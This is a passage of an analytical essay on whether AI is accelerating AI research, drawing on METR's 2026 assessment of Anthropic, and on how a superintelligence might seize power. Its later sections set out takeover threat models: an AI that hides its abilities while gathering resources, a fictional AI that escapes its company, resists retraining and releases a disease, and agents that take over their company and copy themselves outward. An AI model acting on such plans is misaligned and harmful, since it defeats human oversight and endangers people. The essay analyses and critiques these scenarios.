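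Ho and Whitfill wanted people to test this with experiments. An AI company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much less those with small budgets discovered. Researchers could also test how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a company could learn most of what it needs from small runs, and compute would be less of a bottleneck. A third project could measure how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better training data. If most of it does, AI researchers who only improve algorithms would speed up progress less than the models suggest.

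## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

For software to improve a thousandfold within a year, AI research would already have to be going roughly two to four times as fast as its recent pace when AI took it over. The exact speed needed depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI companies are best placed to know how close they are to that speed, but they usually keep the figures private. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let a group of outsiders see some of its figures.

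The outsiders came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Readers can inspect the main measurement of the speed-up, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence about its cause.

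### How METR measured the pace

METR's team was the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic showed the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from its training runs and forecasts for a future model, and let them interview staff, but it could refuse any request. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked entirely from records and interviews.

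The main public measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR plotted the models' scores over time and compared progress before and after October 2025. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the day when most employees could use it instead of a launch date.

AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But when METR varied its method, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be a barely noticeable acceleration, to 2.9. The uncertainty is therefore wider than the confidence interval indicates.

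METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. It judged that progress on clearly specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported METR's plainer version, that Anthropic had made about as much benchmark progress in one year as in the two years before.

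This was less visible in Anthropic's product launches alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explained that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. (RSI means recursive self-improvement.) Including the internal models makes that explanation hard to defend, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9.

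The data still fit a mixture of the two explanations. LessWrong user dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and concluded that the data ruled out a jump alone. But a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one matched the points quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a steeper slope can be expected to continue, whereas a jump might not happen again.

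### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR had no decisive evidence for this guess, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

METR did confidently rule out one rival explanation, because the compute Anthropic used to train its models had not grown fast enough to account for the change. More training compute normally makes a better model, so a company that simply bought chips faster would also show a steeper line.

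Better training methods are harder to rule out as an explanation for faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether straight-line or accelerating curves better predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. People can discover a productive new method like this without much help from AI, and progress speeds up while they exploit it. METR accepted that factors unrelated to AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

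The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) understood METR to think that progress may have sped up for several reasons, but that AI is the main reason it is still going at the faster pace a year later. That is plausible, since the easy gains from a new method should run out. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for believing this, among other things.

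Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. But in July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagreed.

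Kwa's argument depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be and on AI not using more lines to do the same job. There is some reason to doubt this. In a March 2026 entry in *Notes*, its collection of informal research updates, METR estimated that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic's figure counts only merged code, which removes the worst of this problem, but merged code can still be longer than necessary.

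Staff estimates are weaker evidence still. In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees put their speed-up as high as twelvefold. METR gave the answers limited weight because people had thought about them little. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample, wording and coarse choice of answers, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

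METR wrote that in October 2026 Anthropic's AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw signs that this could change soon. So the doubling, if it is real, comes from people working with AI, and the loop Good described, which runs without people, has not yet begun.

### What Anthropic withheld

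METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, but kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure what it showed overall.

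The public therefore has to take a lot on trust. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but a doubling would trigger a threshold in its own safety policy.

That threshold is called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Anthropic wrote in the documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

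Anthropic had sounded more reassuring in its public risk report in August, which said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It thought the public report had understated what was going on.

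In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Reformers expect to see trouble coming, but the outside world learned about this possible warning sign nearly four months late. That delay is tolerable when progress takes years, but it would use up about a third of the time available if AI could go from human level to far beyond it in one year.

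### Do the benchmarks measure the right thing?

Even if Anthropic had published everything, a steeper line on AECI might not mean that AI is improving twice as fast. METR listed several reasons for doubt. Anthropic may have tuned its models to the kinds of tasks in the index, which would raise their scores more than their usefulness. The company's progress before October 2025 was also comparatively slow, so some of the change could be a return to a more normal pace.

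Studying a single company has problems, but so does combining data from several. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used revenue as an example. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total grew, even if neither company was growing faster than before.

The index also has no natural unit, so an increase from 150 to 160 may not represent the same improvement as an increase from 160 to 170. If later points are easier to earn, the line will get steeper even though nothing has sped up. The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them, but a claim that progress has doubled depends on those distances.

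AECI covers work that a computer or another AI can grade, and the most serious doubt, which METR raised, is that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Two weeks later, METR released evidence on this in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update on publicly available models.

The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's "time horizon" graph, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Earlier results showed that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article, reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement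 than at coding.

Two of the new tasks show the difference. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

Designing a good test of AI is part of AI research, so this failure is more informative than a low score on a puzzle would be. It also fits what is known about training. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as in mathematics and coding, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice.

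How much this slows the loop depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. There is a good case that the two are similar, because an AI can get clear feedback on much of the work by measuring whether a program runs faster or a training method lowers a model's error rate. AI has also solved mathematical problems that experts had expected to need deep insight. People who thought a lack of judgement would hold AI back in mathematics were wrong, and they could be wrong about AI research for the same reason.

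But trying an idea takes more compute in AI research than in mathematics. An AI can attempt a proof ten thousand times and throw away the failures, using only the compute it needs to think. To test a new training method, it also has to run experiments, which use scarce compute. Good judgement about which experiments to run would ease that shortage, but METR found that AI's judgement was lagging.

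### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra thinks the assessment was the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, because a doubling of overall progress implies that AI is making researchers far more than twice as fast. Her argument has three steps.

Cotra notes that software is only one source of progress. A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose that software and compute used to contribute equally, each adding one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so software progress must have tripled. If compute used to contribute only half as much as software, software progress must now be two and a half times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up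 and AI's share of it.

Research needs experiments as well as researchers. Cotra uses the same kind of formula that Ho and Whitfill used, and assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To stay at double the old pace, a company needs an ever larger boost from AI, because its human workforce is growing no faster than before. Cotra estimates very roughly that after several months it would need a tenfold boost. She asks readers to imagine every Anthropic researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which would help much more than hiring ten times as many people.

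Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold speed-up in the staff polls, but the agreement is weak evidence. Twelve was the high end of the answers as EconoTimes described them, and Cotra's figure changes a lot with its inputs. The first two steps give a labour boost of 2 to 3 if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the bottom of METR's range, and 16 to 25 if it is three times as fast. With Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight for compute instead of Cotra's one-half, her range of 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 27.

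By the same calculation, if AI had only doubled researchers' output, Kwa's lower bound in July, overall progress would have risen by just 20% to 30%. Both estimates could be right for their dates only if AI became much more useful to researchers in between, or if Kwa's lower bound was far below the true figure.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up researchers still more, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

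If an "old year" is the progress that Anthropic used to make in a year, the company now makes about two old years of progress each year. The table shows how long the next ten old years would take if the pace changed in different ways, and how much the answer depends on compounding.

| What happens to the pace | Time for ten old years of progress |
|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | 5 years |
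| It doubles after every two old years of progress | about 23 months |
| It doubles after every one old year of progress | about 12 months |

METR's headline figure isn't enough to distinguish between these. It compares the average pace in one period with the average pace in another, but to extrapolate, we need to know how the pace is changing within the recent period. A year of data on a handful of models, one of which may have been an unusual jump, is very little to estimate that from. Cotra's conclusion follows from her assumption. That assumption could be true, but the assessment gives only limited support for it.

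Cotra's figures can also support the sceptics. If she is right, Anthropic needed about ten times as much research labour to make twice as much progress, so returns are diminishing steeply. By the first two steps of her argument, going from twice the old pace to four times would require researchers to become about five times faster than they are now, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This is a problem for the loop only if AI can't supply the extra labour, and AI's contribution to labour seems to have been growing fastest.

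### Faster research and an intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's work on intelligence explosions, thought METR's findings were strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He had found that AI was already better at research than he realised, and improving faster. He thought the findings were only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence.

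The speed claim depends on the second conclusion. It covers the period after AI becomes roughly as good as people, so automation before then makes that period start sooner but doesn't shorten it. Davidson divided the feedback loop into three stages and considered what could be learned about each from the new evidence.

The loop begins when better AI supplies more research labour. Davidson made his largest change to this step, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index seemed to have produced a large rise in useful labour.

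The labour then has to produce more research even though compute is limited. Some economists hold that research can't speed up much unless labour and compute both grow faster. Davidson thought the new evidence ruled out the strong form of this view, since labour had grown much faster, compute had not, and progress had roughly doubled anyway. But compute could still become a bottleneck at a higher speed, and he had always found that version more plausible. Some algorithms might also work only in very large models, in which case researchers would need larger training runs to discover or use them.

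METR reported no sign of bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This is relevant to both of Davidson's worries, and he counted it as evidence against the one about large models. However, Anthropic removed the analysis behind METR's finding. A company with no bottlenecks at twice its old speed could also still hit one at five times its old speed.

Finally, more research has to produce better AI. Davidson raised his estimate for this stage a little because reinforcement learning had made progress easier. He thought people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should raise theirs more, since if progress doubled without much extra labour, each unit of research must have achieved more than expected. This reasoning works if the faster pace lasts, but a one-off jump from a larger model would be much weaker evidence of what the next round of research will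 achieve.

Davidson's stages extend the feedback model from the previous section. There, *r* was the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. Let *a* be the number of times research labour doubles when software quality doubles, and let *b* be the weight of labour in research, as opposed to compute. With the supply of chips fixed, the loop accelerates if

*a* × *b* × *r* > 1

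The earlier calculations took *a* to be 1, so with labour's weight at one-third, the loop would accelerate only if *r* exceeded 3. If *r* is 1.2, Forethought's central estimate, the loop would accelerate if *a* were above 2.5. With Cotra's equal weights for labour and compute, that threshold falls to about 1.7. Davidson's largest update concerns *a*, so it could change the conclusion about whether the loop accelerates.

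However, a high value of *a* might not last. While people and AI share the work, a slightly better model can take over a task that was holding everything else up, which speeds up the whole team a lot. Once AI does every task, these gains end. Further improvement has to come from running more copies or from better thinking, and *a* could fall back towards 1 just as people leave the loop. All the evidence from 2026 comes from the period of shared work.

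Davidson concluded that the question was still open. He also noted that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the loop never accelerated, and he doubted that society could cope with that. If software improved at two to three times its old pace, a thousandfold gain would take between two and three years instead of a little over six. That is too slow to count as FOOM by Aaronson's definition, but far faster than the decade or more he expected in 2022.

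## How could a superintelligence gain power quickly?

The claim about power concerns what a superintelligence could do once it exists, however long it takes to arrive. Yudkowsky made the basic case in 2007 in *The Power of Intelligence*, a short essay on MIRI's website. He asked readers to imagine the animals of five million years ago. Predators had teeth and claws, their prey had shells, horns and venom, and no species dominated the rest. The ancestors of humans had soft fingers, too weak to break a tree, and nothing about their bodies suggested that their descendants would walk on the moon, edit DNA or set off nuclear explosions. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake of judging ability by the body when they assume that an AI can't do anything interesting over the internet until somebody builds it a robot body.

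He also argued against the objection that success takes more than intelligence, noting that charisma comes from the brain and that people invented both guns and money. Kosoy made a similar point in reply to Aaronson, who had compared the limits of pure intelligence to those in high school. She said that an AI needn't resemble a clever student, and that a single system could combine the talents of a great scientist, a charismatic politician, a shrewd businessman and a military strategist.

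The essay is convincing about how much intelligence can eventually achieve, but less so about how quickly. People with roughly modern brains lived for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone built a city. The moon landings took the work of hundreds of thousands of people, who relied on knowledge collected over centuries. An AI would have a head start because laboratories, factories and banks already exist. But people own these, and the AI could use them only if the owners handed them over, sold their services or lost control of them.

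This argument is also easy to win by defining intelligence to include power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) described telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel added that, by the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. MIRI risks a similar mistake when it defines superintelligence as AI that far surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones, since an AI that fits this definition could obviously win a war. The harder question is whether an AI that is much better than people only at thinking could become as powerful as an army.

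### The laboratory story

Yudkowsky's old illustration of how a superintelligence might gain power quickly is the story Aaronson doubted, in which a laboratory unwittingly makes nanobots for an AI. The nanobots then copy themselves and build whatever the AI directs them to build next. The AI needs people for only one step, and they don't have to be on its side.

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky called a story of this kind a "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would win. He meant that a real superintelligence would think of something better, so finding a flaw in his version wouldn't make anyone safe. But a lower bound has to be achievable, and this story assumes that an AI could design working, self-copying machines almost entirely by thinking, without years of failed experiments.

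Yudkowsky accepts this because he believes that human scientists learn very little from the data they have. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he suggested that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple might hypothesise general relativity by the third frame. That may be true of a simple, universal law, but it is much less plausible for the behaviour of a complicated molecule in a wet test tube, which depends on many details that an apple doesn't reveal. If the design needs a decade of laboratory work, the story gives no reason to expect a quick takeover, though some other route might still be quick.

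### Bostrom's six skills

Bostrom's account in *Superintelligence* is more general and doesn't require nanobots. He compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and asks which abilities would give an AI similar power over humans. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, listed six of these abilities in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book. The first two columns below follow her summary. The third extends Bostrom's reasoning that an AI with one of these abilities could use it to get others.

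| Skill | Use in a takeover | What else it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself smarter | Every other skill on the list |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | A sensible order for acquiring the rest |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control | Access to computers, money and laboratories |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | More compute for thinking and self-improvement |
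| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport | Better chips and valuable products |
| Economic productivity | Earning money | Hired help and more compute |

So an AI wouldn't need to begin with all six abilities. One that was excellent at programming and poor with people could earn money, rent more computers, improve itself and learn to persuade. Bostrom's example of a takeover has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. It becomes better at this work than they are, which sets off an intelligence explosion. It then hides its abilities and intentions while it gathers what it needs. Once opposition is no longer a threat, it acts openly.

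Bostrom says an AI has a superpower in one of these skills only if it substantially exceeds the rest of global civilisation combined. An AI that could out-strategise, out-invent and out-earn everyone else put together would probably win by almost any route. His account therefore depends mostly on whether an AI could reach that level before anyone stopped it. It might do so in hacking or strategy largely by thinking, but exceeding the world's combined economic output would take factories, mines and power stations on an enormous scale.

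### When a lead becomes decisive

An AI project could fall short of that and still be far ahead of every rival. If its lead were large enough to allow complete world domination, it would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Grace discussed his chapter on this in an earlier post in the series, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Bostrom found that with past technologies of military importance, the leading country was typically only a few months to a few years ahead. Whether a lead of that length would be decisive depends on how much the leader could do before the others caught up.

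In the feedback model from earlier, the same head start can become trivial or enormous. Suppose two companies have the same number of chips and make the same discoveries, but one is always six months behind. The leader takes six months to double its software quality for the first time, so its software is then twice as good as its rival's.

- If r is 2, each doubling takes less time than the last. The leader's software is about 3.3 times as good as the rival's when it completes its third doubling, and more than 100 times as good when it completes its tenth.
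- If r is 0.8, each doubling takes longer. When the leader completes its tenth, its software is only about 15% better.

A sudden take-off would therefore make the power claim easier to believe. A small head start can become overwhelming when progress accelerates, but if progress slows down, a superintelligence would probably face other AIs almost as good as itself. The calculation also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, researchers change jobs, ideas leak and spies steal software, which would all shorten the lead.

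A large lead doesn't automatically give a country or an AI control either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't conquer the world with them. Bostrom argued that an AI might behave differently. Human leaders dislike huge gambles, have moral objections and depend on officials and soldiers who may refuse to obey. An AI that cared only about its goal, and whose copies all shared that goal, would have fewer restraints. This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's reluctance. But the small early stockpile also limited what the United States could do, and an AI with a large lead might face similar practical limits.

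### Speed, copies and coordination

Aaronson's comparison with high school suggests one very clever individual among people who can ignore or overpower it, but most Orthodox scenarios involve something more like a very large organisation.

Thinking speed alone would give a superintelligence a large advantage. Bostrom calculated that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, has used more modest numbers for AIs doing the work of human researchers. He allows a factor of five for running faster, three for working around the clock, two for better coordination and shared context, and two for switching between stronger and cheaper versions of a model as needed. Multiplied together, these factors make each AI as productive as about 60 people. If a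 government took two weeks to decide how to respond to a crisis, each AI would do more than two years of one person's work in that time.

A company that has trained an AI can also run copies of it wherever it has suitable chips, whereas a human expert takes decades to train and can only be in one place. A thousand copies with Greenblatt's advantages would do the work of 60,000 people. In an interview with Greenblatt, Patel described the end point of recursive self-improvement as tens of billions of AIs, each more competent than the top human experts in every field. People who disagree about when this will happen can still agree that the numbers matter. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil differed about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, and they discussed how well AIs would treat people once AIs far exceeded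 humanity in population and cognitive power.

The copies also have to work together. Human conspiracies often fail because somebody wants a bigger share, loses their nerve or talks to the police. Copies of one AI might all want the same thing and could share what they know almost instantly. It seems they don't even need to start as a team. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another cooperated in an attack on another company.

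A million copies of one mind share the same blind spots, which makes them less useful in one respect than a million different experts. If one copy overlooks a flaw in a plan, the others may too, and a trick that fools one could fool them all. An AI might reduce this problem by training copies in different specialities, but the more they differ, the less it can rely on their loyalty. None of these advantages speeds up physical processes such as growing crops or setting concrete, so they matter most in contests conducted through computers.

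### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

Sceptics often ask exactly how an AI would win. The Orthodox answer, sometimes called the argument from surprise, is that people can know they will lose without knowing how. Yudkowsky illustrated this with chess in a 2008 blog post, *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak player can't predict each of Garry Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov, but the player can still predict that Kasparov will win.

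Yudkowsky then imagined a second opponent, who picks moves at random with the same probabilities Yudkowsky would assign to Kasparov's possible moves. He is equally unsure what each opponent will do next, but he expects Kasparov to win and the random player to lose. He can predict the outcome of the game against Kasparov only because Kasparov is steering it there.

Chess ratings express the same thing in a formula. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

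1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 0.91 per game, and one rated 800 points above should score about 0.99. The formula does not take particular moves into account.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks they are safe because they can't imagine how they would lose. Kokotajlo raised it with Aaronson, writing that they partly disagreed over how seriously to take surprising strategies. Aaronson expected that an AI that wanted to kill everyone would mostly have to use known dangers, such as pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change.

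But chess players begin with equal forces. A program can give a beginner a large handicap and still win, but it can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't deliver checkmate. An AI with few resources might be like a grandmaster missing a knight or like one with only a king, and we can't tell which from the argument from surprise. Some games also leave little room for skill. A careful child can always draw against a superintelligence at noughts and crosses. Skill seems to matter much more in gaining power, but luck matters too, and nobody knows how much it would help to be more able than the best human politicians and generals.

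Kasparov's opponents also had his results from thousands of games, whereas no AI has a record of taking over the world. Unlike his opponents, people facing a hostile AI could change the rules, bring in a team of helpers or shut it down partway through, if they noticed in time.

The real world is more dangerous than chess because a superintelligence might understand parts of nature or human psychology that people don't, whereas both chess players know all the rules. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave the example of an air conditioner. Even if medieval engineers saw the complete design, they wouldn't understand why cold air came out, because they didn't know the physics it relies on. Similarly, people could watch an AI prepare to take power and not recognise it. This makes surprise more likely, but someone would still have to build whatever the AI designed.

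### Would an AI find people to help it?

Kokotajlo replies to Aaronson that a capable AI would get factories and power supplies fairly easily. That depends mostly on whether the AI could win human allies. An AI with money could hire people. Others might help because they liked the AI, agreed with its stated cause or wanted an advantage over a rival. If Kokotajlo is right that people will readily hand over control of the machinery, the AI often wouldn't need to recruit anyone.

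In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that small groups of Europeans quickly conquered large regions even though their technology was only somewhat better and they knew little about the places they were invading. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can sometimes take over with a modest advantage in technology, diplomacy and strategy, so an AI might not need godlike intelligence to do the same.

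The case of Cortés supports Kokotajlo's point about allies. Tens of thousands of local warriors fought alongside the Spanish, above all the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons for hating the Aztecs. But smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war, and ships brought the Spanish more men and supplies. The Tlaxcalans also had an army before Cortés arrived. An AI would need to find groups that already had real power and believed they would gain from working with it, and keep them on its side until it could manage without them. There may be plenty of such groups if governments and companies continue to compete as fiercely as they do now. His argument is weakest if these groups come to see the AI as a common enemy early on.

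### The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book combines many of these ideas in a fictional takeover. A company called Galvanic builds Sable, an AI that has a long-term memory and does much of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. One night, the company sets it to work on famous mathematical problems using a huge number of chips. Sable realises that it could better achieve its goals with more resources and freedom, and it finds a way to keep later training from removing its tendency to seek them.

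Galvanic then sells access to Sable, and a copy escapes without the company noticing. The copy gets money, runs on other people's computers and works through humans, many of whom don't know they are helping an AI. At first, Sable doesn't make itself much smarter, because it can't be sure that a more intelligent successor would share its goals. It also sees a risk that another company will build a rival. Eventually, it releases an engineered disease. The survivors need AI to treat the sick and replace the missing workers, so they build more data centres and robots for it. Sable becomes vastly more intelligent only near the end, when it also develops the self-replicating technology that Aaronson found so hard to believe.

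Yudkowsky and Soares present this story as one possible route and expect a real takeover to go differently. They think the ending is much easier to predict than the path, as in chess. The story is still useful because, until near the end, Sable relies less on brilliant inventions than on patience, large numbers of copies and human cooperation. That makes the story closer to Kokotajlo's reply than to the laboratory story. Removing the nanotechnology would slow the final stage but not save the people in the story.

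The story depends most on Sable staying hidden. For much of the plot, it is weak enough that people could stop it if they understood what was happening. It has to steal, recruit, run laboratories and cause a global disaster without anyone tracing these activities back to it. An AI might manage any one of these, but each additional operation is another chance for somebody to notice. The disease also has to work in Sable's favour. Frightened governments might respond by building the infrastructure Sable needs, or they might shut down laboratories and data centres.

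### Takeover from inside the company

In Christiano's recent scenario, the AI starts inside the company that made it, so it doesn't need to escape and build up resources from nothing. In his February 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he warned the audience that it would be "a little bit on the crazier end". In November 2026 he described such a takeover as a near-term danger, in lectures in Toronto and in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarked that apart from the timing, this was close to what Christiano might have said in 2016.

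The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) summarised the steps in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. Automated research sets off an intelligence explosion at a leading AI company. A large group of AI agents at the company stops following human wishes and gains effective control of it. The agents copy themselves to outside computers, until billions of highly capable copies control the infrastructure that runs on the internet. They then overthrow the government.

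The first of these steps already gives the agents some of the world's largest data centres, a great deal of money and the trust of the people they work for. They may also be training the next generation of AI and writing the software meant to monitor it. Christiano therefore doesn't need the part of the power claim about starting with few resources. An AI could be far less capable than the one in Yudkowsky's laboratory story and still be dangerous if a company had put it in charge of almost everything.

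In one of the lectures, Christiano suggested that AIs could keep a government from reacting effectively by recruiting human allies and exploiting conflicts between people (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut them down, they could spread confusion, and ordinary people might not be able to tell whether an AI was out of control or whether the government or a technology company was abusing its power. Officials who need public support, or who are unsure whom to believe, could lose time.

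Confusion can delay a response, but the AIs still have to defeat or control people with weapons. Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, focuses on this gap between digital and physical power in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026). He quotes a similar scenario from Cotra, in which AI agents gain control of their company and then seize military power because governments and armed forces have come to depend on them. He thinks AIs would need some combination of taking over existing weapons, making their own, and persuading or threatening military leaders into not fighting.

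This last step is the weakest part of Christiano's scenario. The early stages take place almost entirely on computers, where AIs benefit most from being fast and easy to copy. How much further they could get depends on how many weapons, factories and essential services people had connected to AI by then, and on whether those people could still take back control.

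## Why might superintelligence not bring power?

Aaronson's doubts about whether superintelligence would bring power start from an AI's dependence on electricity, machines and human allies. An AI that controls a company's computers, for example, still needs people to generate its electricity and maintain the buildings it runs in.

### Electricity, machines and allies

An AI with some money can easily get electricity at first by renting computers in a data centre, where the owner takes care of the power. Keeping the electricity on against the owner's wishes is much harder, because the owner can cut off a customer and the grid depends on thousands of people who deliver fuel, repair lines and replace transformers. LK2, a commenter on Aaronson's post, expected that in a major war people would rather power hospitals than AIs.

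An AI that killed everyone in its first week would therefore soon lose power, unless it already had machines that could do all these jobs. This is a strong objection to the fastest Orthodox stories, but a weaker one to stories in which the AI keeps people alive and working until it can replace them, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

Aaronson told Kokotajlo that automating artistic and intellectual work had turned out to be much easier than automating robust interaction with the physical world, the opposite of what an earlier generation had expected. If that continues, an AI could be a superb scientist well before it could run a warehouse by itself. But we can't infer from the order in which abilities arrive how long the gap between them will last. When Aaronson guessed at least a century, another commenter, Zack M. Davis, asked how well people in 1922 would have predicted the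 limits of machinery in 2022.

People can also do physical work for an AI. Nick Drozd suggested under the same post that an AI might have invented Bitcoin. Anyone can earn and spend it with only an internet connection, and people trying to earn it have assembled huge amounts of computing power, often near hydroelectric dams. Whether or not Drozd was joking, people clearly will build physical infrastructure for strangers if it pays. But the miners own their machines and would switch them off if mining stopped being profitable.

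An AI could probably buy electricity and machinery and hire helpers on the same terms as anyone else, but the people who provide these things could also withdraw them. To have the kind of power that worries the Orthodox, it would have to reach a point where they couldn't withdraw them before enough of them objected. How hard that would be depends partly on what people had already handed over. A commenter called Michael proposed a mirror image of Aaronson's argument, in which even a weak AI does a lot of damage because people give it too much unsupervised power.

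### When thinking is only part of the work

Aaronson also expected bottlenecks at the point where a laboratory has to build what an AI has designed. Some arithmetic shows how much difference a single bottleneck can make. Suppose that developing a new drug takes people ten years, with six years of physical trials and four years of thinking. If an AI does the thinking *s* times as fast, the project takes

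6 + 4/*s* years

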